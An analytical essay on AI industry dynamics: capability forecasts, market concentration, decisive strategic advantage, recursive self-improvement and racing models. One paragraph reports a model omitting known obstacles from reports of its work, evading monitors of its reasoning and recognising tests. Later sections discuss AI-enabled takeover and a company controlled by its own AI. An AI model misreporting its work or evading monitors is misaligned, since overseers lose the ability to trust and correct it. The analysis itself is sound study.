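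Meta is the exception. Llama 4 Maverick was not a reasoning model, and it was about as far below the old trend as Meta's best model had been the previous July. The forecasts failed only for developers who adopted the new recipe.

### Another break in 2026?

Epoch's trend line also predicted a record of 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's new model 166, less than a point above the trend. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia. The score had risen 8 points in about two months, compared with the two or three points expected from the trend.

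The score is still just inside the interval, and one model isn't enough to establish a trend. The comparison is also imprecise because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, scored 126 in the September data but 122 in Globaia's chart. Some of the November jump may come from this recalculation.

Better evidence of a change comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is roughly 29 points a year instead of 15. METR was confident that faster growth in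 computation wasn't the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from using AI in research.

It is harder to say whether this is happening across the field. When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has been catching up, but it may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't do much to resolve these questions, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

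Most forecasters seem to have missed the acceleration. Globaia recounts that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had published forecasts three months earlier in which even its most bullish member gave a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected it either. He thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one step up. If so, the forecasters probably made the same mistake because they were all looking at the same public models.

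### Five laboratories

A small invented example shows why similarity can make one laboratory easier to predict and the whole field harder. Suppose there are five laboratories, and each ends the year somewhat above or below its expected trend:

deviation = √ρ · Z + √(1−ρ) · ε

Z is a shock that affects all five laboratories, such as a new training method that everyone copies. Each laboratory also has its own shock, ε, such as a failed training run or a good idea it keeps secret. All the shocks are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how similar the laboratories' recipes are and equals the correlation between any two laboratories' results. The square roots keep the variance of each laboratory's result at 1 for any value of ρ.

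Averaging the five results cancels out much of the private luck but none of the shared shock, so the variance of the average is ρ + (1−ρ)/5, which rises with ρ. The gap between first and second place shrinks as ρ rises, because Z shifts all five results equally and doesn't affect the gap. The best of five independent draws is on average 0.67 above the second best, so the expected gap is 0.67 · √(1−ρ).

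| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left in one laboratory's result once another's is known | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Variance of the average | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Variance of the best result | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Expected gap between first and second | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

If one unit is worth 3 ECI points, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 increases the typical error in forecasting the average from 1.3 points to 2.9 and shrinks the expected lead from 2 points to 0.6. The best result, which a record like the ECI frontier tracks, also becomes harder to forecast.

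The weakest assumption here is that each laboratory is equally unpredictable whatever ρ is. A recipe that every laboratory uses may produce fewer surprises, because people have more experience with it. But at ρ = 0.9, each laboratory's variance would have to fall by 78% for the average to be as predictable as it is with five unrelated laboratories.

In practice, changes of method are also rarer and bigger than the shocks in the example, so a field of similar laboratories can look very predictable for years. Epoch's 90% interval accounts for scatter around the line and uncertainty about its slope, but not for the chance that a new method will replace the line with a steeper one, so the true range of outcomes is probably wider.

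ρ can also change over time. Reasoning models were at first good luck for OpenAI alone, then became a shared shock once other companies worked out how to make them. Companies that start with different recipes may still move together if they can copy each other quickly. There has been only one reasonably clear break since 2023, so nobody can estimate ρ for the real field with any confidence.

### Which prediction?

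Extending the ECI's trend forecasts average capability, which is more useful to someone planning for AI's broad effects than to someone who cares about one skill. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2 points lower overall but 3 points higher on software engineering.

The next generation was uneven too. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on its own combined index. But Astra leads on building 3D scenes and on a robotics test, while Fable leads on factual knowledge and a set of hard physics problems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including these two, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

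Dangerous behaviour is even harder to predict from a capability score. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the safety report that OpenAI published with those models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, but behaved much like it on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A forecaster could not have predicted from the rise in capability which behaviours would stay the same and which would get worse.

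Similarity might help more directly here. If two models share a base model and most of their training data, a fault in one is a good reason to check for it in the other. The check would still be necessary, since DeepSeek's two models with a common base differed even in their favourite one-word answers. Test results may become less informative, because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that behaves differently under test is hard to predict even from its own results.

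## Does similarity push the field towards a single winner?

If AI companies all sell much the same product, a company that is slightly ahead might take nearly every customer. That similarity might also stop any company from getting far enough ahead to profit. Both can happen, because competition may wipe out profits at first and later drive most of the companies out of business.

### Why large developers have an advantage

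Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, trace the pressure towards a single company to the costs of building and running large AI models. Training a base model is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers the model has. The computation alone for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. Fine-tuning adds a much smaller fixed cost for each line of work, and answering one more request costs comparatively little.

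Suppose training costs $1 billion and each request costs one cent to answer. A developer with 10 billion requests must charge 11 cents per request to break even, while one with 100 billion requests needs to charge only 2 cents. The larger developer could charge 5 cents and make a profit, but the smaller one would lose money at that price. The smaller developer can't easily avoid this competition by specialising, because one general model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, and its owner can enter each new market by paying for some fine-tuning.

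Fixed costs have also risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computation for leading systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Suppose customers together pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer has fixed costs of $5 billion a year. The $30 billion is enough to cover the fixed costs of six developers. If fixed costs triple every year while the $30 billion doubles, it will be enough for four developers after one year, two after two years and one after three.

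Korinek and Vipra see this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could. They don't predict that it will prevail, because the market is growing as well. (In the journal version, Korinek and Vipra (2025) mention natural monopolies in the abstract, but still only as a possibility.)

For most of 2026 the market grew faster than the old trend in costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion by late August. That is a 3.5-fold increase in eight months, but it doesn't show that profits rose, because the two companies have also taken on far larger costs.

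None of this requires AI systems to be alike, since developers with completely different designs would still want to spread their fixed costs over many customers. Similarity matters because it changes what developers compete on.

### Same recipe, different budgets

When developers share a recipe, the one that uses the most computation should have the best model. In the scaling law L = A · C^(−b), where L is the model's error and C is the amount of computation, these developers have the same A and b, so only C differs. If b is 0.05, doubling computation cuts the error by about 3.4%. A rival with half the leader's computation could match the leader with a recipe whose A is about 3.4% lower, but not if everyone uses the same recipe. The leader could then spend its larger revenue on more computation and stay ahead.

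The same arithmetic keeps the lead small, since doubling an enormous budget yields an improvement of only 3.4%. But Korinek and Vipra note that researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a new company has to pay extra to hire them away. Well-funded newcomers can still catch up. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the top three models on a popular leaderboard. The market seems to be open, but only to the few willing to spend enough.

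### Small advantages and large market shares

A small lead in quality can bring a large lead in sales if buyers all choose the better product. Economists often model this kind of contest with the formula

p = x^r / Σx^r

Here x is one competitor's strength, p is its share of the prize, and the sum covers all competitors. The exponent r sets how strongly the outcome depends on differences in strength. If two products have strengths of 55 and 45, the stronger one gets 55% of the market at r = 1, 60% at r = 2 and 88% at r = 10.

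Careful comparison is one thing that makes r large. Suppose the better model wins on 55% of tasks. If each buyer tries both models on a single task and buys the winner, the better model gets 55% of buyers. If each buyer tries 101 unrelated tasks and buys the model that wins more of them, the better model gets about 84%.

A 55-to-45 advantage is realistic. In November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o ranked first on a leaderboard based on users' choices between two models' answers. Korinek and Vipra calculated from the ratings that it had a 55.3% chance of beating the second-placed model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on any one request.

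Similar products also make r larger. When two models have the same strengths, buyers have little reason to choose the slightly worse one, but if one is better at programming and the other at medical questions, buyers will divide according to what they need. Habit makes r smaller, but it usually protects the company that already has the customers.

A large r gives the winner a large share of the market but doesn't make that lead last. If the 55-to-45 advantage passes to the other company, the first company's share falls from 88% to 12% when r = 10. Something like this may have happened in 2026 among businesses that buy through OpenRouter, where switching is easy. Counting only OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's share of spending rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after the release of GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s. These figures come from Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026),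 which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

For OpenAI's share to rise from 20% to 60%, its appeal relative to Anthropic's would have to rise by only about 20% if r were 10, but more than double if r were 2. OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most, so r may well be smaller in the rest of the market.

### How identical products lose money

In Bertrand competition, companies with the same product compete on price alone. If one charges $2, another can take all its customers by charging $1.90. The undercutting stops only when the price reaches marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. At that price, no company earns anything towards its fixed costs.

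Suppose customers want 10 billion jobs done each year and will pay up to $4 for each. Every lab spends $1 per job, plus $5 billion a year to keep its model competitive.

| Situation | Price per job | Yearly profit after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs with identical models | $1.00 | −$5 billion each |
| Five labs, one with a model worth 20 cents more per job | $1.20 from the leader | −$3 billion for the leader, −$5 billion for each of the others |
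| Five labs, each the only one able to do its own fifth of the jobs | $4.00 | +$1 billion each |
| One lab | $4.00 | +$25 billion |

The lab with the slightly better model wins every customer and still loses $3 billion. To break even, its model would have to be worth 50 cents more per job than its rivals' models. If investors tire of the losses and four labs close, the survivor can raise its price to $4 and earn $25 billion. Similarity between models therefore hurts the leader's finances at first and later reduces the number of labs. Newcomers may stay away even when the survivor is very profitable, because their arrival would restart the price war.

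Copying weakens the survivor's position. Suppose anyone can run an open-weight model for $1 per job, and it is worth 50 cents less per job than the survivor's model. The survivor can't charge more than $1.50, which only just covers its fixed costs. It also has to keep improving its model, because the open one will keep getting better.

Real prices have moved in the direction this example suggests. Korinek and Vipra thought that competition in 2024 was close to the Bertrand kind, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of that year, from $17 to 50 cents, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Some of the drop must come from cheaper computation rather than competition.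 But OpenAI also cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% two months later.

There is more evidence of AI companies losing money than of them leaving the market. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million in the same quarter on much higher revenue. Both companies are also spending heavily to grow, so these losses don't prove that there is a ruinous price war.

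Fixed costs are still a risk when sales are uncertain. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025, which is about five years of revenue at its November run rate. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, that slow growth could leave it short of cash because many of its costs are fixed while its income depends on how much customers use its models. It also can't save money by keeping an old model on sale for years, since more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

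Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of online platforms, when many companies accepted losses in the hope of being the one that survived. They suggest that rising costs had already led to some of the deals of 2024, such as Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff. If AI companies go through a similar contest, the survivor might not have the best model. Google and Meta can pay for years of losses with advertising revenue, which Anthropic doesn't have.

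The comparison with platforms has limits. People join a social network because their friends use it, but one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. A developer can learn from its users, but that advantage hasn't been decisive so far. The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, points out that OpenAI had the best model and an enormous lead in users in the summer of 2023. OpenAI did not keep pulling away from its rivals, as it should have if learning from users were a strong enough force.

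### The lead has kept changing hands

GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times up to June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at just over three months. That autumn, Claude Fable 5.2 passed GPT-6 Astra about two months after Astra's release.

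These are changes of model, so the count includes cases where a company replaced its own best model. Just three companies made all the record-setting models behind Epoch's trend line. This history is good evidence against a single runaway leader, but it doesn't show that many companies can reach the frontier.

Other developers are close behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. In April, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4.

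A four-month lead, or 8 points, can matter a great deal on hard tasks. On a benchmark with the steepness of 0.2 used in the earlier example, a model 8 points ahead would score 83% where the other scores 50%. A customer with easy tasks might not notice the difference, but one with very hard tasks might have only one or two models to choose from.

Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. But this comparison only includes models up to December 2025, and the gap has probably narrowed since. The strongest open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, so if they were four months behind, the best Chinese models were at most four months behind.

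DeLong uses the same index to argue that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. He relies on a calculation by Paul Kedrosky, who found that the best model used to score 26% higher than the model at the 90th percentile and now scores only 6% higher. The trend may be real, but the percentages don't mean much because the index has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score would shrink a 6% gap at around 150 to about 3.6% without changing any model. A 6% gap at that level is also about 9 points, or more than seven months of progress at the recent rate.

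### Where the money goes

Revenue is much more concentrated than capability. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together had 69% of the generative AI market at the end of 2023, and Google had 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the published revenue figures, and Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI.

Anthropic's latest run rate comes from a company filing, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's run rate comes from the Wall Street Journal, as reported by Freedom Bunker, and the quarterly figures are from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The run rates are unaudited.

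| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, start of 2026 | About $21 billion | $9 billion |
| Run rate, summer 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| Run rate, November 2026 | About $50 billion | $81 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |

OpenAI began the year with more than twice Anthropic's run rate. By November, Anthropic's was about 1.6 times OpenAI's. A market that had tipped towards one company shouldn't reverse so quickly.

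The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks. According to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts all the money from sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales. This may also be why Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in September, when OpenAI was telling investors it was about $50 billion. Later reports attributed the difference to partners' gross revenue. If they are right, the OpenAI figure comparable to Anthropic's $81 billion might be closer to $70 billion.

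On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Many customers seem to use a cheap model for most of their work and pay a lot for a better one when they need it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* quotes the investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, which charges less than Anthropic. He thinks the amount of text is a better sign than spending of who will lead in the long run.

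The most concentrated part of the industry is the supply of chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that most developers use to train and run their models. The similarity of developers' methods probably contributes to this, because if every developer wants the same kind of chip, one supplier can spread an enormous design cost over all of them.

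The 98% figure is out of date, and it never covered all AI chips. It left out the processors Google designs, which are a different type. Anthropic's recent contracts suggest that large customers now spread their orders among suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia-based computing power from SpaceX and at least $110 billion for Amazon. But Anthropic told investors that it depends on one manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, for advanced chips.

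Some suppliers are also competitors. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent it computers and resell its models, while also offering their own. Either could favour its own models when computing power runs short. Depending on two cloud companies makes four developers less independent, even if their models are equally good.

### When the buyers are AI systems

Similar AI systems could also concentrate markets other than their own. If companies let AI systems choose their suppliers and the systems have the same preferences, one supplier may get most of the orders. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this in a simulated freight market. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to send, chose among 20 haulage firms every day for 30 days. Each agent named three firms in order of preference, and its load went to the first one with enough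 room. Firms raised their prices when they had to turn work away.

On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents had the same first choice, depending on the run. On average, the three most popular firms received 79% of first choices. These agents ran on an OpenAI model, but models from Anthropic and Google had the same favourite when given the same firms. In one set of firms, the favourite was the cheapest of the established, highly reliable firms. This was a sensible choice for each agent, but it caused trouble because many agents made it.

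The favourite couldn't carry everything, so many loads went to other firms, including some that had no customer ratings yet. By the last days of the month, the top three firms' share of first choices had fallen to about 45%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. In one run, the original favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12%. As the loads shifted, the average price rose by about 80% and the customers' net benefit halved.

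Using a variety of AI models did little to prevent the crowding. When Ezaki and colleagues divided the agents among the three companies' models, the top three firms ended with 41% of first choices instead of 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the agents how much room each firm had left lowered the share to 29%. But the choice of model did matter in other tests. When every agent could see all 20 firms, the top three firms got 51% of first choices with Google's model and never more than 31% with Anthropic's.

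The first-day result is close to a worst case, as Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge, because all the agents had nearly the same instructions. Real companies would give their agents different contracts, tools and rules. But freight companies also have limited capacity, a safeguard that other markets lack. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite still lost most of its share, so limited capacity was the main cause. A software company can often serve nearly everyone who asks, so if AI agents were choosing accounting software, the first day's favourite might keep its customers. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test such a market.

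### The market and the capability lead

Similarity between developers' methods makes a lasting capability lead less likely. It helps rivals copy an advance, and it reduced the expected lead in the example of the five laboratories. The turnover since 2024 fits this explanation, although heavy spending by several companies could have produced the same pattern. A leader might still gain a lasting lead by keeping its methods secret or by using AI to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research.

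The market is more likely to shrink to a few companies than to one. Open-weight models limit what a survivor could charge, and some of the remaining competitors can cover their losses with income from other businesses. Similarity isn't the main cause, because fixed costs would also drive out companies in a more varied market, but companies with distinct products could charge enough to last longer. High market share is a poor warning sign of a single winner, because a company can win nearly every customer and still lose money. A better sign would be a leading developer that stops training its own models and starts selling a rival's.

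## When could a small lead become lasting dominance?

Since early 2024, no model has held the capability lead for much longer than three months. A lead that short could still matter a lot if AI research became much faster. In the extreme case, it would give one company or country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A company or country with this advantage may be too cautious or too ethical to try to dominate, or may try and fail.

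In the scenario usually associated with Bostrom's book, one project's AI improves itself so quickly that nobody else has time to respond. Many people find this unrealistic because technology rarely advances in such jumps and one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world.

### Dominance without a sudden jump

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump in AI progress. Kokotajlo assumed that AI progress would be like the Industrial Revolution, continuous and spread over many projects, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to dominate everyone else.

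His argument starts from the claim that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

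This is a loose analogy, as Kokotajlo more or less admits. A country 30 years ahead would have better factories, weapons and transport, but a company a year ahead in AI has none of these unless it can persuade, pay or force others to provide them.

Kokotajlo also argued that one project could stay ahead even if all the others together discover far more than it does, because it can use everyone's public ideas as well as its own secret ones. Suppose there are 900 public ideas, and the leader has 100 secret ideas while its closest rival has 50. The leader can then use 1,000 ideas and the rival only 950. If having more ideas makes it easier to find new ones, the gap will grow.

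The leader would have to keep its secrets and pay its bills for a few years. Kokotajlo thought both were possible. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. As of 2019, DeepMind had never made a profit, but it had a rich parent company.

Rivals could unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would amount to another project, which might then become dominant. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of the future Kokotajlo had borrowed, accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had in mind a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI systems, that gains power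 over the government through lobbying and activism rather than by going to war with the United States.

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example above, the leader has 50 more ideas than its rival. If the rival gains 10 ideas a month, it is five months behind. If research then becomes ten times faster for everyone, the rival gains 100 ideas a month, and the same 50 ideas put it only half a month behind.

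He compared two projects that make all their own discoveries to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas were public, it would be as if most of the acceleration came from a strong wind behind both cars. The distance would grow only a little, and the gap in time would become much smaller.

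Kokotajlo concluded that shared progress makes dominance less likely but still possible. He thought a company would probably achieve it if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

### What a two-month lead is worth

Suppose capability doubles every D months, and a follower is on the same path as the leader but L months behind. The leader has completed L/D more doublings, so its capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. The table starts with a two-month lag and shows how the leader's advantage changes as progress speeds up.

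| Capability doubles every | Lag stays at two months | Copying cuts the lag to one month | Lag shrinks as fast as the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Half a month | 16 times | 4 times | 1.4 times |

Kokotajlo's two cars without the wind correspond to the column where the lag stays at two months. If all progress is public, the lag shrinks as fast as the doubling time, so the leader's advantage never grows. The real world is presumably somewhere between these cases.

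Secrecy can widen the gap. If capability doubles every half month and secrecy extends the leader's lead from two months to four, its advantage rises from 16 times to 256 times. Kokotajlo also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. A method that takes a rival's engineers six weeks to understand may still take them six weeks when the leader is improving ten times faster. Even after correcting his mistake, he thought this made dominance more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

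The gap grows fastest if only the leader speeds up. Suppose both laboratories start with a doubling time of four months, with the follower two months behind, and the leader then begins to double every month. Six months later, the leader has gained six doublings and the follower one and a half. Including the original half-doubling, the leader is five doublings ahead, a factor of 32. At its old pace, the follower would need 20 months to reach the leader's current level.

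If both laboratories stay on the same path, however, even a huge advantage is temporary. A follower two months behind will reach the leader's present level in two months, whether the leader is 1.4 or 16 times ahead today. If the leader runs into a limit, such as a shortage of chips, the follower will catch up. To dominate permanently, the leader would have to use those two months to do something that its rivals can't later undo, such as shutting down their projects.

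The formula also assumes that the follower must pass through the same stages as the leader. A laboratory with a different method might skip some stages and overtake the leader, much as the first reasoning models jumped above the old trend. Laboratories that all use the same method have fewer chances to do this, but they can usually copy each other faster. Similarity therefore tends to shorten the lag and make the order of the laboratories less likely to change.

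What is doubling also matters, because a company whose AI is 16 times better at optimising code isn't 16 times more powerful. Kokotajlo measured military strength with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four leading AI companies were within 25 points of each other on a different Elo scale, based on people's votes between chatbot answers. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time.

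### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The main reason to expect a much shorter doubling time is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that this process can involve people, AI agents and computers, as long as each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. It doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a similar test. A system has to help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this has to continue from one successor to the next.

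AI systems do more AI research than they used to. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic based these figures on its own records, including Slack messages.

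A larger share of the work doesn't translate directly into faster progress, because the slowest step can hold up the rest. At Anthropic that step is now human code review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The general rule is Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

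*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code used to take half of all research time and is now eight times faster, research as a whole is only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its original pace.

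Anthropic's own estimate was consistent with this. In its August 2026 risk report, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed an earlier Anthropic report, pointed out that such estimates are unreliable when they rely on staff surveys. It also criticised that report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before AI automates all of it. METR later measured a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which also points to a real effect.

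So part of the feedback loop exists. But if research becomes twice as fast and then stays at that speed, the doubling time halves only once. For the doubling time to fall from four months to half a month, research has to keep getting faster.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out when progress would keep accelerating even if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms, but each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration comes down to

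r · u · k > 1

Here r is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. Estimates from past data put r at about 1 and k at about 6.5, so u must exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

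The 15% comes from looking at an ordinary year of progress. Each year, algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient and companies have roughly tripled their research effort. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index (6.5 × ln 3). If each point raises research productivity by 15%, those 7 points roughly triple it, and AI alone can supply the next year's increase in effort. If each point adds only 9%, productivity grows about 1.9 times, and the company has to make up the difference with more people and chips.

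Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is in fact 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and 16 increases of 9% multiply to about four. The staff's estimate is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the recent effect could be larger than this average. If nearly all of the gain came with the last eight points, each of those raised productivity by more than 15%. The researchers think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

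The same estimate implies that a two-month lead today gives the leader roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times the follower's research productivity, which is useful but far below a factor of 16. At 9% per index point, research productivity doubles every 8 points. That takes a little over six months if the index rises 15 points a year, and a little over three months at the rate of roughly 29 points a year that METR's assessment implied for Anthropic.

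Several things could stop the doubling time from falling much further. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs. AI may be good at improving some parts of the process and bad at others, in which case progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Some gains also have a ceiling, since software that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

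Followers could catch up during a stall like this if they reached the same point or found another way past it. A shortage of chips might favour the leader, if it has more chips than anyone else. Selling AI brings in money to buy more chips, so a leader that keeps its best model secret gives up income that could extend its lead. But selling access could let rivals learn from the model's outputs.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it's more likely to begin with software, mathematics and other work that computers can check quickly. A laboratory could then make major advances in algorithms without getting much better at running factories or winning elections. But they also warn that a rapid acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill between companies into large differences in power.

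### Racing for the lead

Developers who expect a small lead to become decisive may cut back on safety work to finish first, even if they don't know that the lead will be decisive. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are to each other. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If μ is large, skill affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

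When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the runner-up by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.6 accepts a 40% chance of disaster, and a team that leads by only 0.2 accepts an 80% chance. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and try to win.

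The table applies the paper's formulas to an example with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
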